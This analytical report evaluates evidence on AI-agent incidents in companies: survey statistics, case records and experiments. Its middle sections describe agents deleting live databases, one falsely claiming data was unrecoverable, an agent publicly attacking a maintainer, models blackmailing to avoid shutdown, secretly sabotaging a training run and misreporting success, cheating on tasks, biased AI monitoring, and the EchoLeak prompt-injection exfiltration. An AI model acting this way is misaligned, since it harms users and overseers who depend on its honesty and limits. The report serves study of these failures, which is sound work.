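Surveys and public lists are likely to undercount leaks more than disruptions, because leaks are easier to miss. People notice when an agent deletes a database because their work stops, but they can carry on as normal after it copies contract prices into an email. Surveys may also overcount leaks, since respondents may say that data was "exposed" when an outsider could have accessed it, even if none did. Verizon would not call that a breach.

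Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the incidents they find. Verizon attributes the missing details in many of its records to a "culture of secrecy" and the difficulty of responding to incidents. Secrecy affects anonymous surveys less than public lists of incidents.

### How common and how costly incidents are

The surveys that separate harm from near misses found confirmed or damaging incidents at 18% and 29% of respondents' organisations. NeuralTrust's figure is similar at 19.5%, or about 36% if organisations without agents are excluded. The Cloud Security Alliance's figures of 47% and 65% are much higher, and the published descriptions don't explain why. A substantial minority of the organisations that answer such surveys have probably had a real incident with an agent. The stronger claim that most companies have suffered harm depends on the Token Security survey, because Gravitee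 counted suspected incidents and the other surveys found harm at fewer than half of organisations.

Much less is known about severity. NeuralTrust reports that 40% of security leaders estimated that a major agent incident could cost $1 million to $10 million. The report's summary places these estimates right after the incidents that respondents had experienced and calls them "comparable to ransomware-level impact", so a hurried reader could easily mistake them for actual losses.

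IBM's figures refer to actual breaches, although the researchers extrapolate the costs rather than taking them from financial records. In 2026, breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The overall average includes the shadow AI breaches, so if 43% of the organisations averaged $5.39 million, the rest averaged about $4.69 million, or about $700,000 less. Shadow AI may not be the cause of this difference, because companies that can't keep track of their software may also take longer to find and contain a breach of any kind.

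Prompt injection looks worse, at an average cost of $5.89 million, but that figure rests on few cases. About 126 organisations in the study reported an attack on an AI model or application. The most common types of attack each affected 27% of those organisations, and prompt injection was not one of those types, so fewer than about 34 organisations can have reported it. One or two very expensive breaches could raise the average considerably.

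All of IBM's averages also cover only incidents serious enough to become data breaches. They exclude cases such as an agent sending a rude email or paying an invoice twice. Multiplying 65% of companies by $5 million would therefore give a figure that is far too high, because the 65% is based on a much broader definition of an incident.

Response times give some idea of how far an incident can spread. In the Zenity survey, 58% of respondents said detection and response take five hours or longer. Mascellino reports that 54.5% of EMA's respondents needed hours and manual work to contain an out-of-scope action, while 32.2% could do it automatically within minutes. An agent with access to payments could do a lot of damage in five hours, even though that is short compared with the months a typical data breach lasts.

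### Why a share of companies is not a rate per agent

A company with 500 agents has many more chances of an incident than a company with five, but a survey counts each company once, whether it had one incident or fifty. A result such as 65% of companies reporting an incident therefore depends on how many agents companies run as well as on how safe each agent is.

Suppose that every company has n agents and that each agent has the same independent chance q of causing an incident during the year. The share of companies with at least one incident is

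S = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and the chance for each agent is

q = 1 − (1 − S)^(1/n)

The table applies this to the Token Security survey's 65% and to VentureBeat's 18% of confirmed incidents. The mean of about 37 agents per company comes from Gravitee's survey, and the other two agent counts are examples.

| Agents per company | Yearly chance per agent if 65% of companies had an incident | Yearly chance per agent if 18% did |
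|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 3.9% |
| 37 | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.04% |

So the same 65% could come from agents that fail about once in five years or about once in 500 years. The first rate would be alarming, but the second might be acceptable for an agent doing low-risk work.

The share of companies with an incident can also rise just because companies use more agents. If the companies with 37 agents doubled the number to 74 and each agent stayed exactly as safe as before, the share would go from 65% to 88%. A security vendor could wrongly present that rise as evidence that agents had become more dangerous. If the number of agents doubled while each became half as likely to cause an incident, the share would barely change, so it wouldn't show that agents had become safer.

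VentureBeat's comparison of companies that share credentials with companies that don't has the same problem. Of the 74 organisations where at least some agents share credentials, 47 (63.5%) had an incident or near miss, compared with 9 of the 22 (40.9%) where every agent had its own identity. VentureBeat calls this an association rather than proven causation, but says the gap "suggests significance". With only 22 organisations in the second group, the gap narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company with hundreds of agents is also more likely than one with three to have a shared credential somewhere, and more likely to have an incident. Sharing credentials is bad practice for other reasons, but to measure how much it adds to the risk, VentureBeat would have to compare companies with similar numbers of agents.

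The formula is a simplification. Agents don't fail independently if they run on the same model or use the same key. When failures cluster, the same share of affected companies can involve more failing agents. Agents also differ in how much they do. An agent that handles 200 requests a day, 250 days a year, handles 50,000 a year. If its yearly chance of an incident is 2.8%, that is about one incident in 1.8 million requests. An agent that runs once a week with the same yearly chance would be far less reliable per task.

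A company can calculate these rates for its own agents if it logs the requests they handle and records each incident and its cost. It should count near misses separately and report the rates by type of access, because a few bad payments among thousands of harmless summaries would barely change an average over all agents.

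## What recorded incidents and experiments show

Case records and experiments can help show whether an agent's ability to act on its own made any difference in an incident, or whether a thief with a stolen password could have done the same damage. A survey's count of companies that report incidents doesn't show this.

### Outsiders who exploit an agent's access

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read a user's emails, files and chats, and an outsider could email the user instructions meant for Copilot. If the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image. Loading the image then sent the data to the outsider, without the user clicking anything.

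Researchers found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said that it had not affected any customers. EchoLeak shows that such a theft was possible and how it would have worked, but there is no record of anyone losing data. An outsider with the user's password could have read the same files, but this attack needed only an email address. Copilot's autonomy mattered little, because it only looked up documents and answered a question. Such a system would not count as an agent under NIST's concept paper.

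In August 2025, thieves stole records from hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chat tool that the software company Salesloft sells for company websites. The companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so that it could log sales leads. The thieves obtained the OAuth tokens for these connections, exported records and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Palo Alto Networks was among the victims. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Google's threat researchers published a warning a few days later.

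The tokens worked for whoever held them, so the thieves didn't have to trick the chat agent. They could have stolen and used tokens from a calendar app in the same way. The case supports the view that agents share familiar access problems with other software, but it is weak evidence for any danger specific to agents.

### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, recounts how a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

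The mistake began in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, but the agent's token had broad permissions and also worked on the live system. Railway let a single call delete a storage volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model.

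Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage at PocketOS and the loss of months of data. The company started rebuilding what it could by hand. According to an article in the AI Incident Database (2026), the story had a "happy ending" thanks to Railway, so the permanent loss was probably smaller than the first reports suggested.

The agent's freedom to choose its next step mattered, because nobody had stolen the token or asked the agent to delete the live database. However, a thief with the same token could have made the same call. Limiting the token to staging would have prevented the loss whether an agent, a script or an employee made the mistake. Separate backups would have made the data much easier to restore.

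A similar deletion had already happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. Lemkin noticed the deletion himself, and the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. If he had believed it, that error might have done more lasting damage than the deletion. Replit responded by separating the databases for development and live use, much the same remedy that PocketOS needed.

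### Agents that work around an obstacle

In both deletions, the agent destroyed something its user wanted to keep. Another agent, called MJ Rathbun, did harm in pursuit of its goal. It ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent broad permissions and tools for personal use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent submitted code to matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

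The maintainer was the target, so the attack was public from the start. It put his reputation at risk, but the agent took no data or money. The agent needed only the ability to publish, and the harm came from how it used that ability. Of the cases here, this one depends most on an agent's autonomy. It happened in an open-source project rather than a company, but an agent that writes to suppliers or job applicants would have similar opportunities to cause harm.

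METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected more cases of this kind in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 incidents in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests of what models can do, and two companies each shared one anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, mostly reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models, and METR believes that most of these occurred in real use. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

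In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent overstepped its task and tried to conceal it. In five, the concealment could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent managed to disable its monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents. The large share of cases from Anthropic may reflect how much the company publishes rather than how its models behave.

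OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for that evaluation, so the intrusion is poor evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office use.

Most failures are much less dramatic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, taken from public posts and sorted by a language model. It classifies 622 as destructive actions and 49 as misuse of credentials. About 79% describe no real damage or a loss the user could recover, while 121 (3.4%) describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports, and like other incident lists, the collection gives no failure rate.

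### Simulated companies

Much of the discussion of agents as insiders goes back to *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic. It placed models in fictional workplaces and gave them an opportunity to do harm. In some scenarios, a model learned that someone planned to shut it down and that it could use blackmail to prevent this. Models from several developers sometimes did so.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's models misbehaved. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Nearly all its safety training had consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model therefore fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction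 often do. Misbehaviour was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Further training on about 10,000 examples in which a model resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the model advised people facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

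The last result matters because training on near copies of a test can improve a model's score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those copies. A company that knows only that a model no longer resorts to blackmail in the 2025 scenarios therefore knows little about how the model would behave in other work, such as handling the company's invoices.

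Lynch and colleagues tested later models in new scenarios. One AI model simulated the people and computer systems around the agent, and another read each transcript and classified the outcome. They ran each tested model through every scenario 20 times.

In one scenario, which is close to ordinary office work, the agent runs on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company. The files show a $35,000 payment to Marcus and a lawyer's instruction not to tell investors their final payout until she approves the figure. Marcus asks the agent to send investors the figure anyway, and later to remove the payment from a list of the company's assets. In one run, GPT-5.5 did both but refused to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another, it passed information to the lawyer and then warned the investors, although Marcus had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count both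 runs as failures because the agent should have declined to help without acting on its own.

In a second scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to a planned training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced some of the run's input with zeros, reported success and admitted the change only when questioned directly. In a third, the agent finds that its company is publishing a misleading safety result, and managers tell it to drop the matter. The table shows how six of the models behaved.

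| Model | Secretly altered the training run | Openly altered or blocked it without permission | Tampered with Marcus's records | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

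The models rank differently in different columns. DeepSeek V4 never secretly sabotaged the training run but tampered with the records every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 often interfered with the training run but left the records alone. Small differences also mean little with only 20 runs per model, since a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models from these numbers, partly because they developed the scenarios by trying them on particular models.

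Researchers also found a problem with using one model to check another. Claude models read transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would help to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told instead that the wrong label would have this effect, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. A stricter definition of compliance cut the 85.6% to 6.7%, mainly because the model now declined to answer. The transcripts concerned issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the result might not apply to a model that checks invoices. Still, a company that relies on an AI reviewer should test whether its verdicts change when it is told how they will be used.

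### Cheating and unsafe use of tools

The security firm Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. An agent may tamper with whatever scores its work, reach its goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or cross a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

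Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives results for 20 models across 25 such scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (Opus 5.5's range is 1.2% to 7.8%), so the order of the best few models could easily change, but the gap between the best and the worst is too large to be due to chance.

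Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, possibly including those whose models it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether each scenario is fair. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used a separate set of tasks, in which agents could skip checks or tamper with the functions that evaluated them. The rates at which they did so again varied across the 13 models, and the lowest was 0%.

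Such figures depend on detecting the cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in agents' records and compared the model's findings with examples that people had identified. Because this monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. It did not tell the models to cheat in any of its tests.

Cheating can also spread when agents see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before seeing any of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating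 neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In some of the experiments, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, so the differences in those experiments show the label's effect. For a company whose agents share a workspace, the lesson is to remove a bad example as well as reject it. But the experiments used tasks with automated checks, and agents that answer customers' emails may have much less to copy.

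Tests of prompt injection measure a different weakness. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) and the AI Security Institute ran a public contest in which people tried to make agents do 44 specific harmful things. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. An attacker who can try repeatedly has better odds. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about half the time. The contest paid people to find weaknesses, so an average company may not face attacks of the same quality.

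Newer results show that a model can resist one danger and be prone to another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to injected instructions in the tracker, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models cheated less. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails should therefore look at different scores from one whose agent writes code unattended.

Goel's small experiment tested an agent's use of its tools directly. The agent ran on GPT-5.1 and could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start automated software pipelines. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences:

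- In 40% of runs, the agent used its command line when the simpler file tools would have been enough.
- In 90%, it followed instructions planted in a file.
- In all runs of the third scenario, it exposed secrets stored in the settings of its environment.
- In all runs of the fourth, a pipeline script sent secrets out.

Goel counts all of these as unsafe behaviour, but running an unnecessary command may do no harm, whereas sending out a secret is a leak. With only ten runs per scenario, the true rate behind the 90% figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The experiment's design is more useful than that figure. Goel gave each scenario a defence aimed at its cause, such as removing the secrets from the environment, and unsafe behaviour fell substantially. Removing the secrets takes little effort and would also help against an intruder.

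### Adversa's scores for 100 agents

In June 2026, the security company Adversa published *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), which compared agent products instead of models. It scored 100 agents on how easily an outsider could compromise them, how much damage could follow and how strong their defences were. It found that only 11% were both capable and well defended.

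Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* makes the result look worse than it is. Another 33% of the agents had strong defences but a smaller range of abilities, so 44% scored well on defence. A company may want an agent that does one narrow job safely. Help Net Security also calls the work independent, although it appears on the website of Adversa, which sells AI security.

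The scoring found that 98% of the agents had the combination Willison warns about: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Neelou and colleagues conclude that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in use. However, the scores describe the agents' features and defences, and don't record successful attacks on all 100 products. The combination makes theft possible, but whether an attack works also depends on the model and on how the company has set up the agent.

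Another finding is that public evidence supports only 17% of the credit that the agents received for their defences. The remaining 83% may include controls that work well but that vendors describe only in confidential documents. A buyer can therefore ask the vendor for proof, especially of sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off environment. Neelou and colleagues estimate that sandboxing cuts their score for the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, though a company shouldn't expect 2.6 times fewer incidents as a result. They also caution that a product with few published flaws may have had less scrutiny.

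### Do staged tests exaggerate the danger?

Critics of simulated workplaces have a good case, and much of it comes from the researchers themselves. Lynch and colleagues looked for striking failures and adjusted their scenarios as they went. An ordinary employee doesn't show an agent evidence of fraud and then ask it to alter the books. If the models in the 2025 scenarios treated the prompt as fiction, their blackmail rates may reflect how the scenarios were written as much as how the models would behave at work.

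Models can also notice that they are in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this possibility in 12 of its 20 runs of the training scenario. It secretly committed sabotage in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%), a difference too small to show that suspicion caused the sabotage. Suspicion can make a model behave better. When researchers suppressed signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Staged tests may therefore understate a danger as well as exaggerate it.

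Lynch and colleagues defend the tests as early warnings that let developers study a failure before agents get more authority. Real cases give this defence some support. The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's test made the same kind of mistake as the agent at PocketOS, but nobody lost any work in the test. However, the failure rate in a test may differ from the rate in real use, even when the mistake is realistic.

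A bad result is also easier to interpret than a good one. A single run in which an agent hides a change proves that the model can do it under those conditions. Good behaviour in 20 runs leaves much more room for doubt, and the doubt grows if agents might behave well only when tested, a concern raised in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*.

Experiments are most useful when researchers change one thing at a time to identify a cause, as Vaid did with the label, or give different models the same tasks to compare their safety in that setting. Case records can show how real arrangements, such as the way PocketOS's backups were stored, turned a mistake into an outage. Neither experiments nor case records can show how often agents fail at work.

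To estimate from a test result how often its agents will cheat at work, a company would also need to know how often they face a comparable situation, which it can learn only from records of its own tasks. Suppose an agent cheats in 4.1% of scenarios that tempt it to, the rate in Gray Swan's tests, and never otherwise. It will cheat about once in 240 tasks if one task in ten tempts it, but about once in 24,000 if only one in 1,000 does.

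## How figures change as they are repeated, and how to check one

A survey figure is usually repeated several times before it reaches a reader. An analyst summarises the answers in a report, a marketing team picks a few of them for a press release, and a journalist shortens the release. A vendor's blog or a policy paper may then quote the article. Each version has to leave something out, often the detail that limited the claim.

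### From questionnaire to policy paper

When a figure is repeated, the wording of the survey question tends to be the first detail lost. In the Aembit survey, respondents who could tell agents from people, but not "very clearly", were later described as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" them.

A press release may describe the survey respondents at the end, where people quoting the release can miss the description. Economist Enterprise surveyed 804 senior managers for a study supported by the security company Rubrik. All worked at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million that already had agents running. Anyone who quotes a percentage from the study as a share of "large companies" wrongly extends it to companies without agents. The release also appeared on the website of the Australian news agency AAP, so a reader might notice the Economist and AAP names and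 overlook Rubrik.

Headlines can combine separate survey findings in misleading ways. Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report*, based on a survey of 725 IT and security professionals, found that 90% of organisations had at least one insider incident in the past 12 months. That figure covers all insider incidents, not just those involving AI. The trade site Security MEA ran the headline *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact*. Readers could easily conclude from it that AI had harmed 90% of firms.

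Leaving out a comparison can also mislead. SecurityBrief UK reports that one in four of 134 security professionals named AI agents and autonomous systems as the greatest threat to their organisation. A larger share, 40%, named outside attackers. A reader who saw only the first figure could think that agents ranked first.

Sometimes a headline makes a claim that the summary below it doesn't mention. TechTarget's *AI is the new insider threat* (2026) promoted a report based on about 3,100 responses from 20 countries. A week later, TechTarget's *97% of firms hit by AI misinformation* (2026) promoted what looks like the same report. The findings listed under the second headline don't include misinformation, so a reader can't tell what "hit" means.

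Other outlets publish press releases unchanged. A radio station's website, for instance, carried a release from the security company Trellix about one of its surveys. A search for a figure can therefore turn up many pages that look like separate confirmations but all come from one survey.

Copying can also make old data look new. In July 2026, the trade site CIO Dive carried Gravitee's release on 3 million agents, seven months after the fieldwork. That is a long gap when the use of agents is growing this quickly. The release announces "new research" without dating the survey. It mentions plans for "millions more in 2026", so Gravitee probably wrote it early in the year.

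It is also unclear how the 750 people in Gravitee's release relate to the 919 organisations that nocode.tech mentions. The release doesn't mention the larger number, which may include the 750 or come from a separate survey. Until Gravitee explains the difference, people shouldn't quote a percentage from one account with the sample size from the other.

A figure can gain authority as it is repeated, because readers trust the name on the page where they find it. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a report on the security vendor's own survey, also appears on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. The page names Darktrace as the original publisher, but a citation that gives only the website makes the survey look like the work of an industry body. The alliance also publishes research notes that it marks as AI-assisted and not officially reviewed, and citations under the alliance's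 name usually omit both warnings.

TIME's *AI Agents Are the New Insider Threat Most Companies Aren’t Watching* (2026) carries the label "Branded Contributor Content", which distinguishes it from the magazine's own reporting. But when someone shares the link, the preview normally shows the headline and TIME's name without the label.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents*, contains software-generated text based on an article about an industry report. In that report, 32% of organisations had a breach related to APIs, the interfaces through which programs use each other's services. The entry's title presents agents as the cause. According to the entry's explanation, however, the article doesn't describe any specific incident in which AI caused harm, and the monitor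 classifies it only as a hazard. The OECD also asks readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view. A policy paper that cited the entry as an OECD finding would leave out these qualifications, and its readers would have little reason to suspect that the 32% figure came from an industry survey.

Academic papers aren't immune either, as Canale and Soulis showed when they changed Snyk's "may be" to "were found".

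### The ransomware paper that MIT Sloan withdrew

A well-documented case of a figure growing in this way concerns criminals' use of AI rather than workplace agents. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan business school, that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in 2023 and 2024. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's data until the organisation pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the security vendor Safe Security.

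The paper started with 2,811 recorded attacks, labelled certain criminal groups as users of AI, and counted every attack by eight of those groups. The table lists the groups with the sources the paper cites beside their names.

| Group | Attacks | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
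| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Darktrace article on stopping an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Page about an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point article on AI-powered ransomware |
| Total | 2,272 | |

The total is 80.83% of 2,811. Even if all eight groups had used AI at some point, this calculation wouldn't show how many attacks involved AI, because it would count every attack by a group that had once asked a chatbot to improve a phishing email.

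The evidence that the groups used AI was also weak. Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that the CISA advisories don't mention AI. Yet these advisories are the sources listed for groups responsible for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three-quarters. The article cited for Akira made a prediction about 2025, which was after the study period. FunkSec, which its source does describe as powered by AI, accounted for 2.6% of all the recorded attacks.

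The claim became stronger within the paper. Siegel and colleagues attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI" in the body, but wrote in the summary that AI "drives" them. In September 2025, MIT Sloan wrote in a blog post that 80 percent of ransomware attacks "now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. The post used "now" to describe data from 2023 and 2024.

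Trade writers went further. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, described the attacks as "powered by artificial intelligence" and said the statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, repeated the figure on a personal blog, and another site syndicated the post. Mugglehead called the paper research by a "top-ranking school", a description that leaves out the vendor.

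Security researchers criticised the paper at the end of October. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", and TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods. Beaumont mainly argued, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that firms that investigate attacks still find criminals getting in through stolen credentials and unpatched devices. Criminals could still be using AI at other stages, such as writing the malware, but those findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI "drives" the attacks. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October, and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* mentions plans for a revised version.

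The paper had been complete for more than six months by then. Even without special knowledge of ransomware, a reader could have added up the eight rows and seen that the 80% figure included groups' entire output. Taking down the original did not remove the copies, and Rosenquist's syndicated post directs readers to MIT's website for a file that MIT has removed.

### Seven checks on a figure from Trellix

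A reader who meets a striking figure about agents can do the following:

1. Find the original report.
2. Read the question and the answers that people could choose from.
3. Identify who answered and who paid.
4. Recover the denominator, meaning the group that the percentage is a share of.
5. Separate what people experienced from what they believe or expect.
6. Look for a second kind of evidence.
7. Restate the claim at the strength that the data allow.

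In October 2026, Help Net Security published an article about a Trellix survey of 600 chief information security officers. The article's description for search engines reads "AI agent insider risk showed up at 95% of companies".

The article itself, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026), reports that 95% of the companies had at least one insider incident in the previous year "linked" to an "AI agent or other autonomous system". The short description leaves out the other systems and changes an incident into a "risk", which every company with an agent has. The original survey report would be a better source than the article. The previous edition, Trellix's *The Mind of the CISO*, printed the question and the number of people who answered it under each chart, and those are the details to look for in the new edition.

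The article doesn't quote the question, and two of its terms could be read broadly. "Other autonomous system" might include a script that runs every night. "Linked" might mean that an agent leaked a file, that an employee used an agent to copy one, or just that an agent's account appeared in the log. Security teams often can't tell these cases apart. Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents* reports that only 26% of respondents to the Arkose survey were very confident they could prove whether an agent had caused an incident. In the Trellix survey, 63% lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools. If both percentages refer to all 600 companies, at least 58% (95 + 63 − 100) reported a linked incident and also lacked that visibility.

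The respondents came from four regions and all worked at companies with over 1,000 staff, so the survey leaves out smaller companies, which are far more numerous. Trellix has a commercial interest in the answers because it sells software that monitors approved and unapproved use of AI.

For the previous edition, Trellix commissioned the market research agency Vanson Bourne, which screened respondents for suitability. Each of six industry groups supplied between 75 and 103 of the 500 respondents, so the agency probably filled quotas. If the 2026 survey used the same method, its sample wasn't random and the 95% describes only the people who took part. Near-unanimous answers are also common in this series. In an earlier edition, 99% of respondents reported a cyberattack in the previous six months.

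It is slightly unclear whether Trellix's 95% is a share of all 600 companies or only of the 587 that had an insider incident of any kind. About 570 companies had an incident linked to AI if it is a share of all 600, and about 558, or 93% of the full sample, if it is a share of the 587. The share is very high either way, so this ambiguity matters less than what "linked" means.

The article also gives a more informative breakdown of insider incidents at the 587 companies. On average, 43% came from careless or accidental actions by people, 29% from deliberate abuse by people, and 28% from AI or autonomous systems. So people still accounted for most of the incidents, although the 95% might suggest otherwise.

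The 28% also gives a rough idea of how many incidents the respondents must have had in mind. Suppose each incident had an independent 28% chance of involving AI. A company with n incidents would then have at least one involving AI with probability

1 − 0.72ⁿ

With three incidents each, about 63% of companies would have had one. To reach 570 of the 587 companies, or 97%, each would need about 11 incidents a year. That is believable if an incident can be as minor as an email to the wrong person, but not if it means a serious breach. Alternatively, respondents who have to divide their incidents among three categories may assign some to each, even if they don't remember a particular case. Pogorelec warns that the 95% figure doesn't show how many incidents were serious.

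The 95% is at least a report of experience, although deciding that AI was "linked" to an incident takes judgement. The 79% who expect an AI-assisted attack in the next 12 months are making a forecast. The article's headline rests on the 78% who include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, which describes how companies classify agents, not what the agents have done. That figure also depends on the wording. In DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year*, only 19% classed agents as equivalent to human insiders. Both figures could be right, because a company can include agents in its insider-risk programme without treating them like staff.

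Other surveys provide a partial check on the 95% figure. The share of companies with an AI-linked insider incident can't exceed the share with any insider incident. That second share was 98% in the Trellix survey and 90% in Gurucul's, but PwC's *Insider risk*, a survey of the firm's UK clients, found only 33%. PwC's clients may be different kinds of companies, and the three surveys may define an incident differently. Still, if 33% were typical, the 95% figure couldn't be true of companies in general.

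A second kind of evidence has to come from something other than a survey. Pogorelec mentions two real cases. In June 2026, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The other is the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Both are serious, but neither agent was an insider, because the organisation whose systems it entered hadn't granted it the access. They are evidence that agents can break in, which is a different danger from the one Trellix asked about. Verizon's records can't be used to resolve this, because they have no category for agents. A single company's best evidence is its own incident records, where someone can look up what "linked" meant each time.

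The claim that survives these checks is narrower than the one in the search description:

*In a 2026 survey by Trellix, which sells tools for monitoring AI use, about 95% of 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees reported at least one insider incident in the past year that was linked to an AI agent or another autonomous system. The survey doesn't establish how often an agent caused the incident, how much harm followed or how common such incidents are at other companies.*

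### What a better study would need

A better study would use a random sample of companies, which researchers could draw from an official business register. They could include a disproportionate number of large firms, which probably run most of the agents, and weight the results to correct for this. A simple random sample of about 400 companies would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Researchers would also have to publish how many companies refused and compare them with those that took part, because a company that has lost track of its agents may be reluctant to let anyone count them. Companies would probably cooperate more with a statistics office than with a vendor.

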